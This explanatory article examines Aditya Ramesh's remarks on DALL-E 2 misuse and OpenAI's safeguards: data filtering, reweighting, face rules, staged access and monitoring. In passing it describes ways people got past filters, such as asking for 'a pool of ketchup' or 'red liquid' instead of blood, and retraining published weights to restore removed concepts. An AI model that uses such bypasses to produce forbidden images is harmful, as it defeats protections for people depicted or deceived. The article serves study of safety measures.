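# Aditya Ramesh and the misuse safeguards in DALL-E 2's staged release

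## What Ramesh said and signed about DALL-E 2's risks

DALL-E 2 is the American company OpenAI's system for making and editing images from a written description. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022, gave it first to a small group of testers, and let in more people in stages before opening it to the public on 28 September 2022. The company knew that people might use it for pornography, propaganda or fake photographs, so it filtered the images the system learned from, limited what users could do with real people's faces, and kept most applicants on a waitlist for months.

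Aditya Ramesh is the researcher most often associated with DALL-E 2. He was lead author of *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the 2021 paper that introduced the first DALL-E, and a VentureBeat reporter (2023) called him the inventor of DALL-E and co-inventor of DALL-E 2. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) described DALL-E 2 in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. The paper has five authors, and four of them (Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alex Nichol and Casey Chu) claim equal credit in a note on the first page. Ramesh also co-wrote the paper on GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image model on which DALL-E 2 builds. By September 2023 he headed the DALL-E team, and in 2024 he co-wrote OpenAI's report on Sora, a model that makes video.

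In interviews, Ramesh mostly talked about what DALL-E 2 could do, and said less about misuse than readers might expect from one of its makers. Dhariwal, other colleagues, reporters and OpenAI itself made most of the statements about safeguards, so it is easy to credit Ramesh with remarks that somebody else made.

### From a prompt to an image

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, another OpenAI model, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures how well a given sentence describes a given image. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a picture and a good caption for it get similar lists. When a user types a prompt, a first model (the "prior") predicts the embedding that a suitable image would have. A second model (the "decoder") then draws an image to match. With y for the prompt, z for the image embedding and x for the finished image, Ramesh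 and colleagues wrote the process as

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

The system picks an embedding that is likely given the prompt, then an image that is likely given both. Each step involves chance, so one prompt can give many different pictures.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The journalist Will Heaven explained in MIT Technology Review (2022) that researchers train such a model by scrambling an image a few pixels at a time until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. OpenAI's decoder produced an image 64 pixels on a side, and two more diffusion models enlarged it to 256 and then 1,024. Much of the realism came from classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Ramesh told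 VentureBeat that nobody on the team had expected "such a drastic improvement" from it.

DALL-E 2's realism changed what a bad actor could do. In *Move over, Photoshop*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2022) pointed out that the first DALL-E drew in a cartoonish manner, often against a plain background. Few people would have taken its output for a photograph. DALL-E 2 offered photographic detail, down to shadows and reflections, to anybody who could type a sentence. Kahn listed racist memes, propaganda, disinformation and pornography among the likely abuses. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalled telling a journalist as early as 2016 that software would produce any picture people described within a few years, giving the example of Donald Trump taking a bribe from Vladimir Putin.

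Editing brought a further problem, because a forger no longer had to invent a whole scene. A DALL-E 2 user could draw a box around one part of a picture, type the change they wanted and leave the rest alone, putting a single false detail inside an otherwise genuine photograph. The system could also produce variations on an existing picture. It splits the picture into the part CLIP recognises (roughly, the subject and style) and the leftover detail, then decodes again with some added randomness. Ramesh called inpainting, the technical name for editing one region of an image, "clean and elegant to implement using diffusion". That is a fair point about the engineering, but the same ease worried people like Kahn.

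### The launch coverage of April 2022

Two articles from launch week come up most often when people look for Ramesh's views on misuse, one in MIT Technology Review and one in The Verge. Ramesh told MIT Technology Review how fast the system worked and how useful it could be to designers, and he played down the polish of its images as something the team had not set out to achieve. But in that article the reporter describes the safeguards, and Dhariwal explains why OpenAI was releasing the system gradually. The Verge quoted Dhariwal but not Ramesh.

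Other launch stories follow much the same pattern. In *Fortune*, Kahn did not mention Ramesh but quoted Nichol, who hoped that such tools would "democratize the ability for people to create whatever they want". Kahn attributed the safeguards to OpenAI, reporting that the company had tried to remove harmful images from the training data, applied rule-based filters and human review to the images the system made, and restricted access to a screened group of testers.

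The statements in the Axios report *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022) are the hardest to attribute. OpenAI researchers gave the outlet a demonstration, and the reporter wrote that "the OpenAI researchers" were taking steps against misuse. They had removed violent content from the training data, they filtered violent or pornographic prompts, and people reviewed the images that users shared. Each image also carried a small rainbow signature in its bottom right corner. Ramesh may well have been present and agreed with all of this, but the only statement Axios attributed to him by name concerns creativity, so the safeguards can be credited only to the group. He said that the system could break images down into their essential components and blend them, and that this "can be viewed as a kind of creative ability", to the extent that people also take an idea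 from one place and apply it to something new.

### The passage he signed

Ramesh's firmest statement on misuse in 2022 is in the DALL-E 2 paper, published that same month. It takes up the last two paragraphs of section 7, "Limitations and Risks", which total six sentences and follow a discussion of technical flaws, such as the system's trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

Ramesh and colleagues noted that image generators carry risks of "deceptive and otherwise harmful content", and referred readers to the GLIDE paper, where several of them had discussed these risks. They wrote that the new system's better performance raised the risk above GLIDE's, because the technology leaves "fewer traces and indicators that outputs are AI-generated" as it matures, so people more easily mistake generated images for authentic ones "and vice versa". The reverse mistake includes dismissing a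 real photograph, of a crime for instance, as a fake, a harm that can occur without any forgery. They also asked for more research on how the new design affected the biases a model picks up from its training data.

Their own evidence only partly supported the warning. When human raters compared images from DALL-E 2's design with GLIDE's, they chose the new design's as more photorealistic 48.9% of the time, with a margin of 3.1 points either way, which is a tie or a very slight loss. The clear gain was in variety, where raters preferred the new design 70.5% of the time. Both sets of images were machine-made, so the test could not show how often a person would take either for a real photograph. The sentence about fewer traces makes more sense as a forecast about image generators in general than as a measured result for this one. It was still a sensible forecast, and more variety is some help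 to a forger who needs several different pictures of an event that never happened.

In the second paragraph, Ramesh and colleagues argued that a model's risk depends on where and how a developer deploys it. They named four things to look at: the training data, the guardrails, the setting in which people use the model, and who gets access. On this view, the same trained model could be fairly safe behind a filter and a waitlist but much less safe on a stranger's computer. This became a practical question in August 2022, when Stability AI published its model Stable Diffusion for anyone to download.

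The paper does not describe any particular safeguard. It refers readers to the system card, OpenAI's document on DALL-E 2's risks, tests and protections, which it credits to five of Ramesh's colleagues: Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Ramesh therefore put his name to a general account of the danger and a principle for assessing it, but not to the detailed work. There is no way to tell which of the paper's five authors drafted the risk passage, but Ramesh, as first author, shares responsibility for it with the other four.

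### Interviews while access was still limited

Ramesh discussed the limited release in an interview with the British magazine BBC Science Focus. The article, *Dall-E 2*, is undated, but OpenAI was still running its waitlist at the time. He said that the team wanted to put the research into people's hands and that, for the moment, it was interested in "getting feedback on how people use the platform". He said he was "definitely interested in deploying this technology more widely" and that OpenAI had "no plans for commercialisation".

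These are his most direct published words on DALL-E 2's staged release, and they don't mention harm. Feedback on how people use a system could include how they abuse it, but it could equally mean which features artists like. The safety reasoning comes from the reporter, who wrote that a slow release let OpenAI monitor growth and develop its safety procedures. The reporter also described a three-stage safety policy: a filter on the training data, a second filter for subtler matter such as political content, and human review of every image. The reporter thought the human review could not last as the product grew. The best-known trick for getting round the filters, asking for "a pool of ketchup" instead of blood, also comes from the reporter's text, not from Ramesh.

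His remark about commercialisation is harder to reconcile with what his chief executive said later. Sam Altman told Heaven that when the team first played with the new model, in late 2021, "It was very clear that this was it—this was the product". Altman said this in December 2022, after OpenAI had signed up a million users in two and a half months, and that success may have affected his memory. Ramesh was repeating the company's position at launch, when Kahn reported that OpenAI described DALL-E 2 as a research project and not a commercial product. Kahn also warned that OpenAI's language research had often turned into products within about 18 months. OpenAI moved DALL-E 2 to a wider beta release in July 2022, three months after announcing it. Ramesh's remark is good evidence of what OpenAI was telling people that spring or summer, but weaker evidence of what it intended.

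Three more sources from 2022 look promising, but there is no confirmed remark by Ramesh on misuse in any of them.

In mid-July, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published Eliza Strickland's article *DALL-E 2's Failures Are the Most Interesting Thing About It*. The engineering professor Karl Stephan discussed it the following month in *AI vs. Artists?* (Stephan, 2022). He repeated a line from "one of the OpenAI researchers", whom he did not name: "DALL-E doesn't know what science is". The researcher was explaining why the system makes up scientific pictures that look right and mean nothing. Even if that researcher was Ramesh, the remark is about accuracy. Stephan also gave his own views, praising OpenAI's care in screening training images and choosing users, and imagining what teenage boys might do with an unrestricted version.

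On 18 October the research firm Emerj released a podcast interview with Ramesh for business leaders looking for uses of AI. In the episode description, Emerj (2022) promised an explanation of the technology "in layman's terms" and a discussion of its future as a "creative co-pilot" for people at work. The description does not mention misuse, though it may have come up in the interview.

The third is Heaven's feature on generative AI, which MIT Technology Review published on 16 December. Heaven relied on Altman for the story of DALL-E 2's beginnings and on artists and outside researchers for the worries about the technology. Heaven did not quote Ramesh in that account.

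### After the public release

In January 2023, when anybody could use DALL-E 2, Ramesh gave VentureBeat a long interview for the second anniversary of the first DALL-E. He said his main interest from the start had been to push the research as far as possible. He had expected DALL-E 2 to be "just" an update, and its usefulness surprised him. He hoped that people who wanted to build things with OpenAI's technology could "easily access it through our website". This was about the most open support for wide access he gave anywhere, and he attached no warning to it. But he was speaking of access through OpenAI's own site, where the company could still refuse a request or close an account.

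The criticism in that article came from other people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that developers had "all but abandoned" individual rights and consent in gathering their data, and the AI researcher Matt White said that DALL-E 2 had ethical issues as well as problems with quality and consistency. Ramesh came closest to the subject when he corrected a misunderstanding. He said people imagine that the model pastes together pieces of pictures from a database, when it actually learns "an abstract representation" of concepts during training and no longer uses the training images when it makes a new one. He did not connect this with safety, but if what a model learns about violence or nudity is spread through its parameters, deleting the offending pictures after training will not remove it. That would give developers a strong reason to take those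 pictures out before training starts.

In September 2023 OpenAI announced DALL-E 3, and Ramesh, by then head of the team, demonstrated it to The Verge. He used ChatGPT to help design a logo for a ramen restaurant in the mountains, and one result showed a peak with noodles for snow. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, addressed safety instead, saying in The Verge's *OpenAI releases third version of DALL-E* that she had "high confidence" in the safety measures but that the model was not perfect. The company described its work with outside testers who try to break the system. This looks like an ordinary division of labour, in which engineers show the product and policy staff answer for its risks, and the separate authorship of the 2022 system card fits that pattern. Such a division would explain Ramesh's near-silence on misuse at least as well as a lack of interest would.

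Ramesh's clearest statement on careful deployment came in February 2024 and was about Sora, which OpenAI had just shown to the public without releasing. He told MIT Technology Review that the company was "making sure we have all our bases covered". The approach was similar to DALL-E 2's, but the quote isn't evidence of what he thought when DALL-E 2 launched in April 2022, because he said it nearly two years later, about video, when the public was far more alert to AI fakes.

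For DALL-E 2, the nearest equivalent is a company statement. OpenAI lists Ramesh first in the research credits on its product page, *DALL·E 2*. On the same page, OpenAI says it began the release with "a limited number of trusted users" and slowly added more as it "gained confidence in our safety systems". It does not attribute this statement to Ramesh or anyone else in the credits.

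## Filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data

OpenAI had already tried a much harsher form of training-data filtering four months before it announced DALL-E 2. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters, which the team, including Ramesh, chose not to publish. They wrote that releasing it without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). So they trained a smaller model with 300 million parameters on a filtered collection of images, and published only that model's weights.

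### GLIDE without people

The GLIDE team tried to remove all images of people, violent objects and two hate symbols common in the United States, the swastika and the Confederate flag. To find people, they labelled several thousand random images by hand and trained a simple classifier on the images' CLIP embeddings. An early classifier missed people who were poorly lit or partly hidden. Switching to a version of CLIP that captures finer detail fixed the cases they had noticed.

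The researchers set the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of people, then checked a fresh batch of 1,024 images and found no misses. A batch that small can't rule out that about 0.3% of the remaining images still showed people. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for the filtered model, about 67 million captioned images remained out of several hundred million, so 0.3% would be roughly 200,000 pictures.

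The filter seems to have worked. Nichol and colleagues wrote prompts meant to make the small model draw people, but it never produced a recognisable one. It also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than an equally small model trained on the full data, though nobody had filtered those symbols out. The team suspected this was because the filtered model had fewer images to learn from. The filtered model could still edit existing photographs, which the team listed as a misuse problem for further research.

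They also tested the filtered model in combination with other software. When guided by a public version of CLIP that had been trained on unfiltered data, the model produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP worked about as well with an image model that anyone could already download, so the release added little to what people could do, although developers who filter a model still can't control what other people combine it with.

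GLIDE's filter removed images of people from the training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) judged this filter sufficient against direct misuse but pointed out that it leaves a model far less general than any commercial or open one. Few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept images of people in the training data and filtered out graphic violence and sexual content.

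### How OpenAI built the DALL-E 2 filters

OpenAI explained the method in a 2022 post on what it called pre-training mitigations. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) credits the post to Alex Nichol in its references.

OpenAI first wrote a specification for each category of image it wanted to catch. For each category, it then trained an image classifier on a few hundred images that fit and a few hundred that didn't. So few examples can't represent a collection of hundreds of millions, so OpenAI put most of its effort into finding the classifier's mistakes and having people label them.

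The classifier's false alarms were easier to find than the images it missed. The team set it to flag almost anything suspicious, and people labelled what it flagged. Most of those pictures were harmless, so the classifier learned what not to flag, and the labellers saw less unpleasant material. This method did not reveal the missed images, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each version on the rest. When the versions tended to miss a particular violent or sexual picture, software searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones, and people labelled those too.

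The team then had to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes an image. A low threshold catches nearly all the banned images (high recall) but also removes many harmless ones (low precision). OpenAI prioritized recall, reasoning that it could always teach a model something new later with more data, but that making a model forget what it had already learned would be much harder. Later research has supported the point about forgetting. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned in *Pristine Models* that removing many concepts from a finished model can damage unrelated abilities, partly because the same parts of a network contribute to several concepts.

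OpenAI's cautious filtering removed about 5% of its dataset, which must be at least ten million images. The company admitted that most of them did not break its content policy.

To see whether the filters worked, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when prompted for it. OpenAI published no figures for this comparison, so the post supports the claim that filtering helps but doesn't show by how much.

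### Fewer women, and a repair

The same comparison showed a problem OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Pictures of women in the original data may have been sexualised more often than pictures of men, so even an accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also have been biased. To measure the effect, the team compared word counts in the captions before and after filtering, and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Mentions of women therefore fell by only about 9% relative to mentions of men, which looks small beside the change in the pictures of chief executives, but a count across the whole dataset can hide a much larger loss in one kind of picture.

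To correct the imbalance that filtering caused, OpenAI reweighted the remaining images so that some counted more than others during training. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats but 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are then of cats, and counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

Nobody can work through hundreds of millions of images this way by hand, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to set the weights. It received equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and had to guess where each one came from. Call its estimate that an image came from the unfiltered set p. If u is how common that kind of image is in the unfiltered set, and f how common it is in the filtered set, then

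$$p = \frac{u}{u+f}, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{u}{f}$$

OpenAI writes the weight as P(unfiltered | image) divided by P(filtered | image). This equals p / (1 − p), where p is P(unfiltered | image), because the two probabilities add up to 1. In OpenAI's example, p = 0.8 gives a weight of 4. If p = 0.75, the weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Such images are three times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering counts three times. The formula also fits the example of cats and dogs. Dogs fall from half of the data to a third and get a weight of 1.5, while cats rise from half to two thirds and get 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

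OpenAI deliberately kept this second classifier weak. A classifier powerful enough to reproduce the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, because that rule removes none of them, and equal weights would not correct for the filter's effects. A weaker classifier learns broad categories, such as pictures of women in general, and can detect when the filter removed a large share of the images in a category.

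After reweighting, the drop in the frequency of "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" became 1% more frequent than in the original data. OpenAI's sentence names the two words in the wrong order, but either way the gap between them narrows from eight percentage points to two. These figures are for the weighted captions. For generated images, OpenAI said only that a model retrained with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples OpenAI had found.

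OpenAI used weighting only to bring the filtered model back in line with the unfiltered one. This was a limited aim, because the unfiltered model already favoured men as chief executives. Weighting also can't restore lost variety, since counting one photograph of a woman three times doesn't add photographs of other women.

### Lighter filters for DALL-E 3

In its October 2023 system card for DALL-E 3, OpenAI reported that it had eased the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for material it considered especially important to remove, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI made the change, it said, because it left more images to train on and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. This was a sensible correction because the first filters had discarded many harmless pictures.

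It also left more for DALL-E 3's other safeguards to catch. ChatGPT could refuse or rewrite a request, classifiers and blocklists screened the text, and another classifier checked every finished image. An early version could still make sexual pictures, and testers got round the text checks by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood, a version of the ketchup trick. Checking the finished image catches some of what the text checks miss, because the result doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

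On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version of OpenAI's image classifier caught 1.6% of them and the best version caught 78.1%. On images from early users, the rate rose from 73.5% to 93.9%, while false alarms on a separate test fell by about half. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again and steer the diffusion process away from whatever had triggered the flag.

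OpenAI has kept both kinds of protection since then. Its *GPT-4o System Card* lists graphic sexual material among the things the company filters from image datasets, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions "rigorous filtering" of training data. But the published measurements now concern the later checks. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the standard mode with prompts designed to break its rules. Of 3,112 images, 685 broke them, and the checks on prompts and pictures together caught 658 of those. A current model can evidently still draw much of what OpenAI forbids, and the company relies on stopping the picture before the user sees it.

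### How much filtering achieves

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provided the figures missing from OpenAI's 2022 post. The researchers trained the same image model repeatedly, changing little except the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. They generated 10,000 images with each version, nine tenths of them from prompts meant to produce harmful content, and used classifiers to assess the results.

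| Training data | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| Nothing that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| Nothing that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |
| Real web images, with nothing that the main classifier flagged | 23.1% |

Cleaning the original collection cut unsafe output by about a fifth. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to more unsafe output in a set of one million than in a set of eight million. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to filtering. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to filtering, perhaps because they depend more on context than on knowing what something looks like. On this evidence, OpenAI was right to give sexual imagery its own filter in 2022.

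OpenAI had also worried that an unfiltered model might produce graphic images for people who hadn't asked for them. Friedrich and colleagues found no sign of this. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images from every version were unsafe, which is roughly the classifiers' error rate. But the study's training images were mostly harmless and AI-generated, while images from the web include more harmful content. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, such as a picnic in the park.

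Even after the strictest filtering, 13.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. Unsafe training images that the filter missed are an unlikely explanation, because even under the looser filter most of the other classifiers agreed that only 1% of the remaining pictures were unsafe. Replacing the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, with one trained for safety reduced the 16.6% only to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the model assembles unsafe scenes from harmless parts. For example, a model that can draw people, knives and red liquid has most of what it needs to depict a stabbing. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly, but it is consistent with the fact that image generators are built to combine things they have never seen together.

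Further training also weakened the protection. When the researchers trained the cleanest model a little longer using only safe, attractive pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. OpenAI had treated later training as a convenient way to restore what an overcautious filter had removed, but it can apparently also restore some unwanted abilities unintentionally.

Researchers disagree about how much filtering harms a model's legitimate abilities. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality, but Sundara Rajan and colleagues did, and argued that a photograph of a rifle also teaches a model about light, shadow and camera angle. In one test, they treated 131 dog-related categories in a standard image collection as safe and the other 869 as stand-ins for banned content. A model trained only on the safe categories drew less realistic and less varied dogs than one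 trained on everything.

The two results are compatible because Friedrich and colleagues removed about 1% of their images, while Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed most of theirs. OpenAI removed 5% for DALL-E 2, which is much closer to the first case. It also deleted almost a quarter of its data as near-duplicates to stop the model from reproducing training images, possibly including people's photographs, and human raters slightly preferred the result. To avoid any loss from filtering, Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose training on everything but confining what the model learns about banned concepts to a separate branch. The developer then removes that branch before the model is used. In the dog test, this method nearly eliminated the banned categories and kept most of the quality, but it works only for concepts that the developer lists before training.

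However, average quality is a poor measure of which groups filtering harms. Creţu and colleagues tested removing pictures of children from the training data, which child-safety groups recommend for models that also learn from adult sexual content. They used a harmless stand-in for abusive images. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and their pictures of women and mothers changed. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) similarly reports that a filter meant to select images that match their captions discarded data about women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates. The gender skew that OpenAI found in 2022 was therefore not unique to its own classifiers.

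Dataset builders still accept false alarms in order to catch more harmful images. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) removed an image if any of three detectors flagged it, and safety filtering as a whole removed 2.1% of their collection. But even a strict rule misses images that the detectors can't recognise. The best of more than 20 methods that Creţu and colleagues tried found only 94% of the children in their test data, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions.

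They concluded that current filters of this kind give limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none once it publishes the weights, because users can train the missing concept back in. Friedrich and colleagues nonetheless regard filtering as one of the more durable protections for a published model, since anyone who downloads it can delete the checks on prompts and pictures. Retraining takes more effort than deleting those checks, so filtering may still hold back casual users.

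## Limits on faces, and access in stages

OpenAI left pictures of people in DALL-E 2's training data, so the model could draw convincing faces. Filtering out violence and nudity does little to prevent a fake photograph of a senator shaking hands with a gangster, which contains neither. OpenAI dealt with this kind of misuse through rules and checks around the model, and by expanding access gradually.

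### The path of a single request

In August 2022, asking DALL-E 2 for a photograph of police arresting a well-known politician would have broken OpenAI's content policy, which banned violent, adult and political images, among others. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, describes using the system that July under a list of eleven banned categories.

A written policy stops only people who intend to follow it, so a filter also checked prompts. If the filter recognised a violation, DALL-E 2 produced no image. NPR, which tried the system during its research phase, reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2022) that users instead saw a warning that they could lose their accounts if they kept trying to break the rules. Grimm, whose own offending request mentioned the Pope, calls this moderation "exhaustively punitive". Grimm admits that this is one user's experience, but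 a filter that leans towards refusal will also give the same warning to some people who meant no harm.

The forger might instead have uploaded a real photograph of the politician and asked DALL-E 2 to add the police. In August, a second check would have rejected the upload because it contained a realistic face.

If a request passed these checks, the model generated the image. OpenAI says on its product page that it used "advanced techniques to prevent photorealistic generations of real individuals' faces". The page doesn't explain these techniques, so outsiders can't judge how well they worked.

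The last step was monitoring, for which The Decoder lists limits on how many images a user could generate at once and human review of questionable content. Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI deactivated accounts when reviewers confirmed a violation. Users had already downloaded or shared the images in Jang's figures, so this step could punish a forger and discourage others, but it often came too late to keep the picture from leaving OpenAI's site.

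### What the first testers found

In February 2022, two months before the announcement, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system, a practice developers call red teaming, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has used outside red teams for its major models ever since. The DALL-E testers found a type of wording that got sexual images past the defences, which OpenAI strengthened before deployment.

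OpenAI published the findings in its system card, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, by Mishkin and colleagues. The newsletter *Year 2049* listed the card's main subjects as explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation, economic effects and copyright. In a summary preserved by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that without enough guardrails people could use such models to deceive others, and that this "could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". Ramesh and his co-authors' paper made the same point.

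In the card, OpenAI also used the term "spurious content" for explicit or suggestive images that the user didn't ask for, such as a real gun when the user wanted a toy. A filter that checks only the prompt can't prevent these images, because the prompt itself is harmless. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a paper on finding such failures, notes that OpenAI admitted it had done only limited testing for them and needed much more red teaming.

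OpenAI followed one of the testers' main suggestions, which was to open DALL-E 2 only to trusted users at first. A couple of dozen experts can find a hole in a filter, but OpenAI needed more users to learn how often ordinary people would find it and how many would want to.

### From 400 people to anyone

OpenAI changed its rules on faces as it let more people in:

| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rules on faces |
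|---|---|---|
| April | Up to 400 people | Software rejects prominent politicians; testers asked not to share realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more each week | No change |
| Early summer | Still a limited preview | Sharing realistic faces allowed; uploads of realistic faces and likenesses of all public figures blocked |
| 20 July | Invitations to 1 million people begin | No change |
| About 20 September | Still by invitation | Uploading and editing faces allowed |
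| 28 September | Anyone who signs up | No change |

OpenAI later described the first group as 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, while Vox and others reported about 400 people. OpenAI's own employees account for the difference, according to the breakdown in Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. Employees received 200 of the 400 places. Another 165 went to "company friends" (board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff) and ten to creative professionals, which leaves 25 for researchers. OpenAI's description of the 200 people outside the company is generous, since more than four fifths of them were company friends.

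The timeline at the end of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the start of the preview in March and the beta in June, both a month too early. An archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gives April and July, which match the company's dated announcements.

OpenAI said it capped access at 400 users partly to keep the number of images low enough for people to review. But when the waitlist ended, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. Reviewing every image for five seconds would take about 2,800 hours a day, or the full shifts of roughly 350 people.

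The steps were also less even than "gradual" suggests. Adding 1,000 people a week for nine weeks would have brought the original 400 users to about 9,400. In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people, about a hundred times that number. OpenAI had hoped to speed up the weekly invitations, but even if it had added people at ten times the announced rate, the July expansion would still have been about tenfold.

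The beta also replaced the preview's limit of 50 images a day with credits. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month. Each credit covered one prompt, which produced four images. Another 115 credits cost $15, or about three cents an image. That price might discourage somebody who wanted to flood a website with pictures, though a forger may need only a single good image.

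### Why OpenAI changed the face rules

In May, Jang said OpenAI had asked testers not to share realistic faces on public sites because it was still studying the biases that DALL-E 2 had picked up from its training data. OpenAI also wanted testers to report bad examples.

When OpenAI lifted the restriction in early summer, it gave a different reason. In a notice to testers, copied into the forum thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, it said two new measures would reduce the risk of deceptive content. DALL-E 2 would reject uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, including celebrities. Until then, it had rejected only likenesses of prominent political figures.

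This change separated realistic faces that belong to nobody from likenesses of real people, which the old rule had treated alike. An invented face can still mislead, for example as the profile picture of a fake account, but only a likeness puts a real person in a scene that never happened. Vice described the faces that testers could now share as those of "nonexistent people".

Blocking public figures probably protected the famous, while blocking uploads mostly protected everyone else. A model can learn a film star's face from thousands of captioned photographs, so a name in the prompt may be enough to produce a likeness. It has usually learned nothing about a forger's neighbour or former girlfriend, so the forger has to supply a photograph. One forum user asked about less clear cases, including dead public figures such as Napoleon and Elvis, and the Mona Lisa.

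OpenAI addressed the bias separately and later. In July it announced a technique that made pictures of people more varied when the prompt mentioned neither race nor gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Researchers noticed that the system seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. By the time of the announcement, testers had been free to share realistic faces for some time. Either bias had never been the main reason for the restriction, or OpenAI decided it could tolerate the problem for a few weeks.

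In September OpenAI dropped the block on uploaded faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) quotes the company's email to users, which mentioned a reconstructive surgeon using DALL-E to help patients visualise results and filmmakers wanting to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI also said it had built "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse". According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), the company had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests while trying to reduce false alarms.

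The surgeon's case is strong, and banning every uploaded face was crude, but the ban was easy to enforce because software only had to detect a face. The new rule required the system to determine what the user was doing with the face, which is much harder. Mistakes would harm private individuals most, and the upload block had protected them. OpenAI gave no figures for the new techniques in either report.

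### What the monitoring figures count

In May, after users had made more than 3 million images, OpenAI's Jang reported that the company had flagged fewer than 0.05% of "downloaded or publicly shared images" as possible violations, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those.

Jang's percentage covers only the images that people downloaded or shared, and she didn't say how many that was, though The Decoder described the 0.05% as a share of all generated images. Applied to all 3 million images, these rates give 1,500 flags and 450 violations, which are upper limits on what OpenAI caught among the downloaded or shared images. If people downloaded or shared one in ten, there were at most 150 flags and about 45 confirmed violations.

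They put no limit on what it missed. To estimate the true number of violations, one would need to know how many of them the monitoring finds:

$$\text{actual violations} = \frac{\text{confirmed violations}}{\text{share of violations caught}}$$

If the system caught 90% of violations, the 450 confirmed cases would imply 500 in total. If it caught 10%, the total would be 4,500. OpenAI did not say in May 2022 what share the system caught. The 30% figure is the approximate share of flagged images that were confirmed as violations, so it doesn't show how many violations were missed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to check a random sample of unflagged images.

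The figures still show that monitoring led to action against accounts, and they would probably have looked worse if early users had been abusing the system openly and on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence about users who knew how to avoid attention.

### Can a small group show what the public will do?

OpenAI's main argument for releasing DALL-E 2 in stages was that it could learn from users what it could not work out in advance. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that because so much is unpredictable, it is "valuable to get in contact with reality". Analytics India Magazine reports that OpenAI hoped to gather as much information as possible on where the risks lay. In September the company credited this learning with "making wider availability possible".

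OpenAI did learn some things from releasing DALL-E 2 in stages. It heard about the surgeon and the filmmakers only because people were using the system, and it revised its filters several times between April and September. A small group of users is most useful for this kind of revision, since honest users soon notice when a filter refuses something harmless.

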